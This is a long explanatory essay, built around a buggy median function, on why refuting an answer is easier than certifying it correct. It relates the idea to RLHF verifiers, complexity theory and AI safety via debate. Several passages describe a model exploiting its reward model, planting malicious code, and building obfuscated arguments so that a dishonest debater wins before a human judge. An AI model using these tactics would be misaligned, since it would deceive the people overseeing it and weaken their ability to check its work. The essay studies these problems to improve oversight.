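# Why refuting an answer is easier than certifying it correct

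## What are refuting and certifying, and why do they matter in training AI?

Refuting an answer means showing that it is wrong by finding one flaw that invalidates it, while certifying an answer means establishing that it has no such flaw. Logicians and software testers have long known that refuting is easier, because one counterexample disproves a general claim, but even a long run of successes doesn't prove it. This difference now matters in practice because developers train language models on ratings of their answers. A person or a program rates an answer, and training shifts the model towards answers that get good ratings, so what the model learns depends on what the judge was able to establish.

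A small piece of code shows the difference. Suppose a user asks a model for a function that returns the median, the middle value of a list of numbers, and gets this:

```python
def median(values):
    """Return the median of a non-empty list of numbers."""
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The code is tidy and has a helpful comment. It sorts the list and returns the middle element, so it correctly returns 2 for [3, 1, 2]. But a list of even length has no single middle element. The documentation for Python's *statistics* module defines the median of such a list as the mean of the two middle values, which is 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4]. The function returns 3. That one input refutes the function, no matter how many other lists it handles correctly.

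Suppose somebody has not thought about lists of even length. They try [5], then [8, 1, 3, 9, 9, 2, 7], then a hundred more lists with an odd number of entries, and every result is right. The function can also be right by luck on a list of even length. It correctly returns 2 for [1, 2, 2, 5] because the two middle values are equal. Passed tests may reasonably raise this person's confidence, but no number of them would certify the function, even if it were correct, since there are always lists that nobody has tried. To certify it, somebody would have to reason about the code and cover every length of list.

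HumanEval, a set of programming problems from OpenAI for measuring how well models write code, includes this task. The copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data sets, has five tests for it, three of which use lists of odd length. The faulty function passes those three and fails the other two, so without those two tests it would get a perfect mark. Other tests in the set have let wrong programs through. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on the errors of automatic checkers, that expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold lowered measured pass rates by as much as 19 to 29 percent.

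### Finding, confirming and certifying

Refuting the median function involves two tasks, which different people can do. The first is finding a flaw, which means searching an answer for an error that nobody has pointed out. Here, someone has to think of trying [1, 2, 3, 4]. The second is confirming a flaw, which means checking whether a particular alleged error is real and invalidates the answer. Here, someone has to work out that the median of that list is 2.5, run the function and see that it returns 3. Certifying is a separate task because it concerns every error the answer might contain, including those nobody has alleged.

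An alleged flaw has to be confirmed, because the allegation can be false. HumanEval's description of the median task gives 15.0 as the median of [-10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20], while its own test for the same list expects 8.0. A reader who trusts the description would conclude that a correct function is wrong. Sorting the list shows that the test is right, since the middle numbers are 6 and 10 and their mean is 8. Longer test suites can mislead in the same way. Gupta and Joshi mention a study of MBPP, another set of programming problems, in which some programs passed the original tests but failed an extended set. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong. A flaw can also be real without making the answer wrong, as with a misspelt comment.

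Confirming a reported flaw is easy when whoever reported it has already narrowed the question. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, gave an example in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023). If a model writes an entire code base, people will struggle to find the subtle bugs in it. If a second model points out a line and an input on which that line does the wrong thing, a person only has to look there. Leike cautioned that "you might not find all the problems in the code base" this way. He also acknowledged that proving a bug can take a complicated test case, which itself needs checking, so confirming is not always quick.

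It is safe to say that refuting is easier than certifying if refuting means confirming a flaw that has already been found, since checking one flaw usually takes less work than ruling out every possible flaw. The claim is less safe for finding a flaw. Someone hunting for a bug in the median function starts the same way as someone trying to certify it, by going through cases. The hunter can stop if a bug turns up early but otherwise has to keep going, and a search thorough enough to expose any bug amounts to a certification. So when errors are rare and well hidden, finding one may be hardly easier than certifying that there are none.

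### How judgments become training

The method that brought these distinctions into AI training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break it into three steps. For a chatbot they usually look like this:

1. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. This choice is a pairwise preference.
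2. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices. A reward model is a second model that takes a request and an answer and returns a score; fitting adjusts it until the answers people picked tend to score higher than the ones they passed over.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

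Developers can then repeat the cycle with fresh answers. People do only part of the judging. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, used about 50,000 human comparisons and 300,000 training episodes, according to Leike's essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). The reward model has to generalize from a limited number of human choices to answers that no person has looked at.

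None of these steps requires anyone to certify an answer. Suppose someone asks for a median function, and one answer handles lists of even length in a clumsy extra branch while the other is the tidy function above. A rater who knows about the even case will pick the clumsy one, but a rater who has forgotten it and tests both functions on [3, 1, 2] will get the same result from both and may well pick the tidy one. Either way, the data set gains one preference in the same format. Casper and colleagues make the general point that a reward model imitates human approval, which can differ from what is good, and that a model in training can exploit the difference.

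For mathematics and code, developers can often do without the reward model. A program compares the final result with an answer key, or runs the code on a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the term Gupta and Joshi use. Any program or model that accepts or rejects answers is a verifier, and it can miss errors that its checks don't cover. For example, a verifier that tests the median function only on lists of odd length will reward the faulty version every time.

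### Two ways for a judge to be wrong

A judge who accepts or rejects answers can make two kinds of mistake, and each needs its own number. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. The false rejection rate, *f*, is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. Take 100 answers, of which 80 are correct, and an invented judge:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
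|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| All answers | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The judge rejects 12 of the 20 wrong answers, so *d* is 60%. It also rejects 4 of the 80 correct answers, so *f* is 5%. Papers that count correct answers as positives call *d* the true negative rate and *f* the false negative rate. Gupta and Joshi use *f* and the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, 1 − *d*, which is 40% here.

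This judge gives the right verdict on 88 answers out of 100, but a judge who accepted everything without reading would be right on 80. *The Future of Facts* (2026), a paper comparing how well language models check facts with how well they produce them, uses this kind of baseline. If one candidate in ten is wrong, a useful checker has to exceed 90% accuracy. The two rates alone are enough to identify a judge who gives every answer the same verdict, which carries no information about correctness. Accepting everything gives *d* = *f* = 0, and rejecting everything gives *d* = *f* = 1.

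If an accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, a correct answer earns 1 − *f* on average, which is 0.95 in the table. A wrong answer earns 1 − *d* on average, or 0.40. The advantage of being correct is therefore *d* − *f*, here 0.55. Gupta and Joshi use this quantity under its statistical name, the Youden index.

A checker can catch most wrong answers just by rejecting most answers, so a high catch rate alone doesn't show that it can tell right from wrong. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 recent models on writing programs that check the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, these checkers rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. On one group of tasks, the checkers that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote rejected every attack in the test set but accepted just 23% of the valid solutions.

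A judge's catch rate also depends on which wrong answers come along. *The Future of Facts* contrasts two false statements, that the capital of France is Banana and that it is London; almost any checker will reject the first more reliably. Similarly, anyone who runs a median function that crashes on every list will reject it, but a judge in a hurry misses the even-length flaw. The judge's time and tools affect the catch rate too. For training, a visible error is one that the judge actually notices under the conditions of judging. A programmer may miss an error when skimming code that they would notice with a test suite.

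Someone also has to define "correct" before either rate can be measured. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the aim is valid reasoning, a right final answer that rests on faulty steps counts as wrong, and a verifier that compares only final answers will miss it.

### The premise that judging is easier than producing

The case for training AI on judgments, even though judges err, rests on an assumption that Leike, Krueger and colleagues stated explicitly in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They assumed that for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior." If that is true, people can train a system to do things they could not do themselves, because they only need to recognize success. They wrote that "easier" could mean less labor or fewer insights, or something closer to the formal notions of difficulty in computer science. They noted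 an exception for questions with very few possible answers, because to check a bare "yes", a judge more or less has to answer the question. They thought the assumption holds again if the judge also demands an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

Leike made a bolder claim in the 2022 essay, that "evaluation is easier than generation" is a very general principle. Spectators can tell who is winning a game they could not play well, and buyers can compare smartphones they could not build. He also listed exceptions. For example, it is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a scribble is your signature. The AI researcher Jason Wei made a similar case in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Some tasks, such as Sudoku, are far easier to verify than to solve, and Wei's "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is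 proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei also gave counterexamples. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it.

All of this is plausible, but the examples involve different kinds of judging. Someone who checks a finished Sudoku's clues, rows, columns and boxes and finds no mistakes has certified it, because the rules are few and the check covers them all. A person choosing between two smartphones has certified neither, since both might have a battery that fails after a year. The spectator reading a scoreboard has no hidden flaw to look for.

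Leike also cites evidence from academic research. He estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept or reject a paper 77% of the time. This agreement is good evidence that reviewers respond to something real in the papers, but weaker evidence that they catch errors, because two committees can overlook the same error. Leike claims only that the principle holds for writing a paper that gets accepted.

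Wei's software examples show the ambiguity within a single domain. He writes that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram is working, though building it took a team of engineers years. He also writes that following someone else's code and verifying that it works can take as long as writing it. Both claims are true because they describe different checks. The layperson tries a few features, much like testing the median function on [3, 1, 2], while the person reading the code is trying to rule out bugs. Wei suggests preparing the check in advance, with an answer key or with test cases that have "ample coverage". For the median function, whether the test cases are adequate depends on whether they include a list of even length.

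The premise that evaluation is easier than generation looks weakest when flaws are hidden, as Leike acknowledges. If people fear that a model has planted something malicious in its code, they cannot just run the code to find out, and he suggests that rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw. Yet the same flaw might take only minutes to confirm once somebody had pointed to the line. So whether a program is easier to evaluate than to write can depend on whether the evaluator has to find the flaw or only confirm it.

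In a later essay, *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike is more optimistic about alignment overall, but he notes that many current methods work because people can still read and understand what models produce. He also reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", despite a good part of a year's research. Even when the answers are readable, a person choosing between two of them in RLHF ordinarily gets no list of alleged errors to confirm and has to find the errors, usually in limited time. The premise offers the least support for this task.

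## Why does one flaw settle the matter when many passed checks do not?

To call an answer wrong is to say that it has at least one invalidating flaw, which logicians call an existential statement, while to call it correct is to say that it has none, which is a universal statement. One example can prove an existential statement, so the list [1, 2, 3, 4] is enough to show that some input breaks the median function. But a list that the function handles correctly shows only that this list doesn't break it.

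Popper built a philosophy of science on this difference in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). He argued that no number of white swans entitles us to conclude that all swans are white, but a single black swan would contradict the claim. This refutation uses a rule of logic called *modus tollens*: if a theory implies a prediction and the prediction is false, the theory is false. If the median function were correct, it would return 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4]. It doesn't, so it is not correct. No matching rule lets us infer that a theory is true because its prediction is true. A correct function would return 2 for [3, 1, 2], and this one does, but so do plenty of incorrect functions. When a theory passes a test, Popper wrote, "we have found no reason to discard it", but a later test may still refute it.

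The asymmetry comes from the form of the claim, and it reverses for claims that something exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example "unicorns exist". One unicorn would prove it, but failing to see one in a particular place doesn't show that there are none elsewhere. Similarly, suppose a model's answer is that some unspecified clause of a contract is illegal. If the answer is false, a lawyer can show this only by going through the entire contract. So one flaw settles the matter easily only if a person can point to it and check it, which isn't possible for every wrong answer.

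A vague answer may also be impossible to refute. Popper contrasted "It will rain here tomorrow" with "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow". No weather could refute the second forecast, but it is useless. In his view, a statement conveys more about the world the more possible observations it rules out, so a more informative answer can be wrong in more ways.

### Testing every case

If "correct" means that every case works, the obvious way to certify an answer is to try every case. Hillel Wayne's essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that when a function has a finite set of inputs, testing all of them proves it correct. For example, a function that returns a month's usual length from its number has only twelve inputs, so twelve passed tests certify it. The asymmetry almost disappears here, because refuting the function takes at most twelve tests and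 certifying it takes exactly twelve.

But the number of cases soon becomes too large to check. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave an example in *On the reliability of programs*. His university had a machine that multiplied numbers 27 binary digits long. There are 2^54 possible pairs of such numbers, and the machine could do 2^14 multiplications a second, so trying each pair once would have taken about 30,000 years. Any practical test would cover a negligible fraction of the pairs, and Dijkstra warned that it could miss whole classes of critical cases. He concluded that testing is a good way "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence".

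His alternative was to argue from the program's structure that if certain cases work, the others must work as well. For example, the median function sorts the list and takes the element at position *len // 2*, counting from zero. In a list of 2*k* + 1 elements, that is position *k*, which has *k* elements before it and *k* after it, so it is the middle one. This short argument covers every list of odd length, which no amount of testing could do. The same reasoning also reveals the bug, because in a list of 2*k* elements, position *k* holds the upper of the two middle values, and the function ignores the lower one.

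Dijkstra also acknowledged that the amount of reasoning often becomes excessive, so bugs remain. He noted that the demands grow with the size of the program. If a program has *N* parts and each is right with probability *p*, the chance that the whole program is right depends on *p* raised to the power *N*. One hundred independent parts, each 99% likely to be right, have only a 37% chance of all being right. Certifying the program requires checking all hundred parts, while finding one bad part may be enough to refute it.

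### When the counterexample may be at fault

Refutation is less final than the logic suggests, because a prediction rarely follows from one claim alone. The physicist and philosopher Duhem discussed a famous case in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles, combined with assumptions about how matter attracts and repels them, implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault measured the speeds and found that light is slower in water. Duhem argued that this showed only that the projectile theory or at least one of the assumptions about forces was wrong, although many people had concluded that the theory itself was false.

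Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, extended the argument from physics to all knowledge. He wrote that our statements about the world face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". People can keep any statement, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs. In an extreme case they can plead hallucination or revise a law of logic. Philosophers often group the two claims as the Duhem–Quine thesis, although Duhem's was narrower.

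Popper acknowledged this difficulty in a passage included in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), writing that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced", since someone can always call the experimental results unreliable. A defender can also add a convenient hypothesis or change a definition. Popper therefore treated falsification as partly a matter of method and argued that scientists should adopt rules that forbid these moves.

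The faulty median code can be defended in this way. When a list has even length, it returns the larger of the two middle values, as the *median_high* function in Python's *statistics* module does. The programmer could therefore say that 3 is the right result for [1, 2, 3, 4] and that whoever expected 2.5 was wrong. This defense fails only because the user asked for the median, which is usually defined as the mean of the two middle values. The counterexample therefore depends on an assumption about what the user wanted, as well as on the tester's arithmetic and on the computer running the code properly. Assumptions about what the user wanted do cause trouble in practice, as the mistaken example in HumanEval's own description of the task showed.

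The need for background assumptions seems to weaken the asymmetry only a little. Someone who refutes the function has to defend a few of them, and can usually examine each one separately. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient without taking the patient apart, unlike a watchmaker, who can remove each wheel and inspect it. A person checking code is mostly in the watchmaker's position, because they can look up the definition, redo the sum by hand and run the code on a second machine. Someone who wants to certify the function needs the same assumptions, because a passed test with a wrong expected value is worthless, and still has to account for every other input. Refutation is harder for an essay or a policy proposal, where people may disagree about whether an alleged flaw is a flaw.

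### The view from complexity theory

Computer scientists have a precise version of the difference between "some" and "every". It concerns formulas built from variables that can be true or false. Here is a small one:

(*a* or *b*) and (not *a* or *b*) and (not *b* or *c*)

The formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes all of it true. Setting all three variables to true works, which anyone can confirm by checking each bracket once. Adding a fourth bracket, (not *b* or not *c*), makes the formula unsatisfiable. The first two brackets force *b* to be true, whatever *a* is. With *b* true, the third bracket is true only if *c* is true, and the fourth only if *c* is false.

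Here a short argument excluded all eight combinations of values at once. In general, a formula with *n* variables has 2^*n* combinations, which for 100 variables is more than 10^30. Nordström (2015), writing about the lengths of proofs, notes that satisfiable formulas always have very short certificates. A certificate is extra material that lets a checker confirm something cheaply, and here it is just the list of values that works. For unsatisfiable formulas, nobody knows a method of proof that always yields a short certificate, where "short" means that its length grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length. (Specialists call a proof of unsatisfiability a "refutation" of the formula. In the terms used here it is closer to certifying, since it has to exclude every combination.)

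NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Is this formula satisfiable?" is in NP. In coNP, every "no" has such a certificate. "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" is in coNP, because a satisfying choice of values proves the "no". Every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable if and only if NP equals coNP. Most computer scientists expect that P, the class of questions a computer can answer quickly without a certificate, is smaller than NP, as Basu and Sabin report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish* (2026). If P equalled NP, then NP would equal coNP, because a method that answers a question quickly finds both "yes" and "no" answers quickly.

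These questions are still open, even after a year in which AI systems solved several related problems. *On NP ∩ coNP proof complexity generators* (Krajíček, 2026) derives a difference between NP and coNP, but only from unproven assumptions. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), a blog post from December, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics. An Anthropic proof settled an algebraic analogue in November, but *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the proof's technique can't handle ordinary computation. In October, models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to decide whether a formula with at most three terms in each bracket can be satisfied. According to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*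 (Voss, 2026), Anthropic's algorithm is faster than brute force only for formulas with more than 10^10,000 variables.

Suppose the answer being judged is a program with limited input size and running time, and the right output is easy to compute for any given input. An engineer can write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some input makes the program fail. Values that satisfy the formula give a failing input, so confirming a flaw is quick. Certifying the program means proving that the formula is unsatisfiable.

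Finding a flaw can still be hard. A method that reliably decides whether a formula is satisfiable also decides whether it is unsatisfiable, because one verdict is the opposite of the other. But a flaw is easier to show to somebody else once the search is over. A person who found a bug can hand over one input that triggers it, whereas if they found none, the other person may have to trust them or repeat the search.

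Certifying everyday answers is not hopeless, because NP and coNP concern the hardest formulas as their size grows, and people seldom ask for those. Fortnow notes in his post that even if P and NP differ, programs for deciding satisfiability could work well on the problems people care about. Some universal claims also have good certificates. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook mentions that a prime number can come with material that lets someone quickly verify that no smaller number except 1 divides it. He thinks it is typically harder to show that a problem has no solution, and asks "how do you know whether you've looked hard enough?", but notes that certificates sometimes exist there too.

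The theory doesn't directly cover essays or medical advice, because nobody has a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the essay or advice contains a flaw. One flaw is still enough to refute an answer, while certifying it requires ruling out every flaw, but no theorem determines how much more work that takes in these cases.

### What a clean pass is worth

Most judges read an answer a few times, or run some tests, and find nothing wrong, which falls short of certifying it. Popper denied that passed tests make a theory even probable. He argued that any principle for assigning the probability would need its own justification, which would need another, without end. Still, people who have to decide whether to use an answer need some idea of how far to trust it. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, can provide one if they assume a starting probability.

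Let *p* be the probability that the answer is correct before anyone checks it, and let *d* be the catch rate of a single pass. Assume for now that the checker never rejects a correct answer, and that the passes are independent, meaning that missing a flaw once doesn't make missing it the next time any likelier. After *n* passes that find nothing, the probability that the answer is correct is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)^*n*)

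Suppose half of 1,000 answers are correct, and a checker catches 30% of the remaining wrong ones on each pass. The 500 correct answers survive every pass. Of the 500 wrong ones, 350 survive the first pass, 245 the second, and about 84 the fifth. That leaves about 584 answers, 500 of them correct. Five clean passes therefore raise the probability that an answer is correct from 0.50 to about 0.86, but roughly one surviving answer in seven is still wrong.

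The asymmetry shows in the odds, the ratio of correct answers to wrong ones. Each clean pass multiplies the odds by 1/(1 − *d*), which is about 1.4 here. A single rejection reduces them to zero because, by assumption, the check rejects only wrong answers. No finite number of clean passes can rule out a wrong answer unless *d* is 1.

This extreme contrast holds only if the checker never rejects a correct answer, and Duhem's argument is a reason to doubt that. Suppose the checker also rejects 5% of correct answers on each pass. An answer that started at even odds still has a 14% chance of being correct after one rejection. If false alarms are independent and one rejection in five passes is enough to discard an answer, the checker will discard about 23% of correct answers. It therefore helps to confirm an alleged flaw separately before acting on it.

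### Shared blind spots

Independence is the more dangerous assumption. Suppose that 10% of wrong answers have a flaw that no pass can see, while the checker still catches each of the others 30% of the time. Of the 500 wrong answers in the example, 50 will now survive forever. The other 450 shrink to about 76 after five passes, so about 126 wrong answers have a clean record alongside the 500 correct ones. The probability of correctness is about 0.80 instead of 0.86. If *b* is the share of wrong answers with invisible flaws, the formula becomes

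*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*)^*n*))

| Clean passes | No blind spots | 10% of wrong answers have invisible flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 20 | above 0.99 | 0.91 |
| No limit | approaches 1 | approaches 0.91 |

After one pass the two columns are nearly equal, so someone who checks each answer once would hardly notice the difference. After twenty, almost all of the remaining doubt comes from the blind spot. The 50 hidden errors cap the probability that an answer is correct at 500/550, or about 0.91, no matter how many more times the same checker looks. A different checker might raise that cap. If someone who can see half of the hidden errors checks once after those twenty passes and also finds nothing, the probability rises to about 0.95.

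A tester who never tries lists of even length will miss any bug that appears only in those lists, and a colleague who runs the same test file will miss it too. A second check adds assurance only to the extent that it can catch errors the first would miss.

A catch rate measured on single passes doesn't show how serious this problem is. Two checkers can each catch 30% of wrong answers in different ways. The first has a 30% chance of catching any given flaw on every pass, while the second always catches the same three flaws in ten and always misses the other seven. Measured once on the same set of answers, they get the same score. If an answer starts with even odds of being correct, five clean passes by the first checker raise that probability to 0.86. Five by the second raise it to only 0.59, the same as after one pass.

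Repeated checks also tell us less when some flaws are hard to catch but not completely invisible. Suppose half of the wrong answers have easy flaws, which a pass catches 55% of the time, and half have hard ones, which it catches 5% of the time. The average catch rate is again 30%, but five clean passes now give a probability of only 0.72 that the answer is correct. The early passes catch most of the easy flaws, so the wrong answers that remain mostly have hard ones. The formula with a single catch rate therefore tends to overstate how much repeated checking helps, even if the rate is accurate.

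### The rule of three

The calculations so far need a starting probability, which is often a guess. Statisticians can avoid it by asking how often a program fails rather than whether it is correct. Suppose a program fails on a share *q* of inputs, and someone tests it on *n* inputs drawn independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *q* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if all *n* tests pass, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result called the rule of three. After 300 passed tests, the bound is about 1%.

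The 95% confidence level describes the method, not the chance that the program is correct. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. The bound never reaches zero. A full day of random tests on Dijkstra's multiplier, at 2^14 a second, comes to about 1.4 billion multiplications. If all of them were right, the rule would put the failure rate below about 2 in a billion. But there are 2^54 possible pairs, so the multiplier could still get some 38 million of them wrong.

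The bound also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. Three hundred passed tests on random odd-length lists support the claim that the median function fails on fewer than 1% of such lists. They provide no bound for even-length lists, where the function fails whenever the two middle values differ. If half of users' lists have even length, the function could be wrong almost half the time despite passing every test.

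The same limits apply to testing a checker. If a checker finds all 60 errors planted in a set of answers, the rule of three puts its miss rate below about 5%, but only for errors like the planted ones. If those were all crashes and misspelt function names, the perfect score would give little reason to expect the checker to notice that a median function mishandles lists of even length.

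## Can an answer be wrong although nobody can show where?

The bug in the median function is easy to demonstrate once somebody thinks of a list of even length. But people may have good reason to believe that an argument contains a mistake and still be unable to find it. The alignment researchers John Wentworth and Paul Christiano argued online about how much such errors matter when people delegate work to AI.

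Wentworth thought that people trust checking because they wrongly focus on problems in NP, where solutions are easy to check by definition. His counterexample was writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no method can always determine whether an arbitrary program stops. Christiano replied that nobody has to accept an arbitrary program. A customer who can't understand a program can ask for a clearer one, just as someone who wants a pile of sand over six inches tall can ask for a taller pile if the first is barely over six inches.

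Sending unclear work back helps only if the customer notices that it is unclear, and Wentworth pointed out that an adversary will look for work that only seems clear. He argued that checking is hard whenever it has to hold for every input or against an adversary. He said that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried the death penalty. Christiano answered that by that standard nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

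Christiano mainly replied that finding a flaw is different from confirming it. An attacker can put all their effort into hiding one security hole, while a defender has to search everywhere, so finding the hole may be extremely hard. But once a second AI points it out, as in Leike's example, a person can usually confirm it quickly. Christiano had looked at results from the Underhanded C contest, in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and thought that laypeople could recognize the tricks soon after someone pointed them out. He asked for an example of a real hole that is hard to confirm.

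Another participant objected that reporting and repairing flaws one at a time never certifies anything. When a critic has nothing more to report, any remaining flaws may be ones it cannot detect. Repairs can also conflict. For example, it is easy to design a medical test with no false positives, or one with no false negatives, but very hard to design one with neither.

Wentworth countered that people would mostly fail to notice flaws they can't check, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. Christiano replied that flaws vary in how hard they are to confirm, so researchers can look for ones that take one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours. In software, someone who claims there is a security hole can prove it by breaking in.

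Christiano seems right about software, because a successful break-in is convincing even to someone who can't follow how it works. Wentworth's worry has more force for a research plan or a legal argument, which nobody can test by running it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth later gave the ease of verification as his best guess at the core difference between their views of AI. But confirming a report of a flaw is useful only if somebody can produce the report, and for some arguments neither a person nor an AI can.

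### Debate between two AIs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using an AI to find the flaws in an answer. Two models see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so training rewards each model for exposing the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

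*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One model writes a large change to a code base and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use, so the judge now only has to look up a version number.

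Debate replaces certifying with refuting. The judge checks one small allegation, and accepts the code if an opponent with a strong incentive to find a flaw can't prove one. The reliability of this verdict depends on how good the opponent is at finding flaws.

Debate would be very powerful with a perfect opponent. Suppose a model defends a wrong result from a computation with a million steps. The opponent picks the half that contains an error, then the half of that half, and after 20 halvings a single step remains for the judge to check. Irving and his co-authors proved that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with modest resources can decide any question in PSPACE. This class includes all of NP and coNP, and contains every question that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving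 and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

Real models have limited computing power, so an opponent may not know which half contains the error. The debaters may also be unable to write out the whole argument for the judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation that is short for an AI can become far too long when broken into steps that a human can judge. The debaters can then explore only a small part of it, and they have to choose the right part.

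### Errors that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debates about physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they couldn't simply work out the answers. The researchers fixed several weaknesses in the rules, for example by allowing cross-examination to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous statements. But they found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, even though both knew the conclusion was wrong.

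A calculation can show that a number is not prime without revealing what divides it. If 91 were prime, Fermat's little theorem implies that dividing 2^90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 is not prime. The factors of 91 are easy to find (7 × 13), but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to factor the product of two very large random primes. The Miller–Rabin test, a refinement of the test used here, can still quickly detect that such a product is not prime.

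Let *x* be a product of this kind, and suppose a dishonest debater claims that *x* is prime. If *x* had factors, one of them would be no larger than its square root. So the debater splits the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten intervals and makes ten subclaims, each stating that one interval contains no factor of *x*. Exactly one subclaim is false. The opponent can be confident of that after running the Miller–Rabin test, but doesn't know which subclaim to attack. If it picks an interval that contains no factor, the debater is defending a true statement from then on. The debater splits that interval into ten smaller ones, and so on, until the judge divides *x* by a single number, finds that it is not a factor, and the dishonest debater wins. An opponent that could reliably pick the right interval at every stage would find the factor, and nobody knows how to do that quickly.

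Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe from formal logic. To defend a false claim X, a debater picks another claim B that is about as likely to be true as false, and offers two subclaims:

- B implies X.
- If B implies X, then X is true.

Suppose a debater defends a false claim X by choosing another claim, B, and asserting both "if B, then X" and "if not B, then X." Together these subclaims would prove X, but since X is false, exactly one of them must be false. The first is false if B is true, and the second is false if B is false, so an opponent who doesn't know whether B is true can't tell where the error is. The debater can split each subclaim again in the same way, using a new claim each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 subclaims and only one is false, so an opponent who guesses has less than a 0.1% chance of picking it.

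Honest arguments can be long too, and can also fail if any one step fails, so a judge can't identify dishonest arguments by length alone. In the physics debates, some honest arguments already had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure about a step to side with the honest debater. A dishonest opponent can claim that such an argument must contain an error but that it doesn't know where, which is also what an honest opponent says about an obfuscated argument. In both cases, the few steps a judge checks will almost certainly be correct. Rejecting all such arguments would catch the dishonest ones but would also produce a high false rejection rate.

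It is less clear how often this problem would arise in practice. Barnes and Christiano don't expect the prime number example to defeat debate, because an honest debater could explain that the proof behind the primality test is much easier to check than a search for factors. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes said the general recipe may not work for every claim, given what debaters actually know. She also thought the honest debaters in the physics experiments could plausibly have found sturdier arguments by using more independent lines of evidence.

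### Prover-estimator debate

In the debates described so far, the opponent has to locate the error. Brown-Cohen and Irving's protocol asks less of it. One model, the prover, gives an answer and defends it. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each part of the defense is to be true. In the version of July 2026, a debate goes like this:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is "yes". The prover has a chance of a small initial reward, and this chance equals the probability that the estimator gave to the prover's answer.
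2. The prover states whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the question into subclaims that together would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false in combination.
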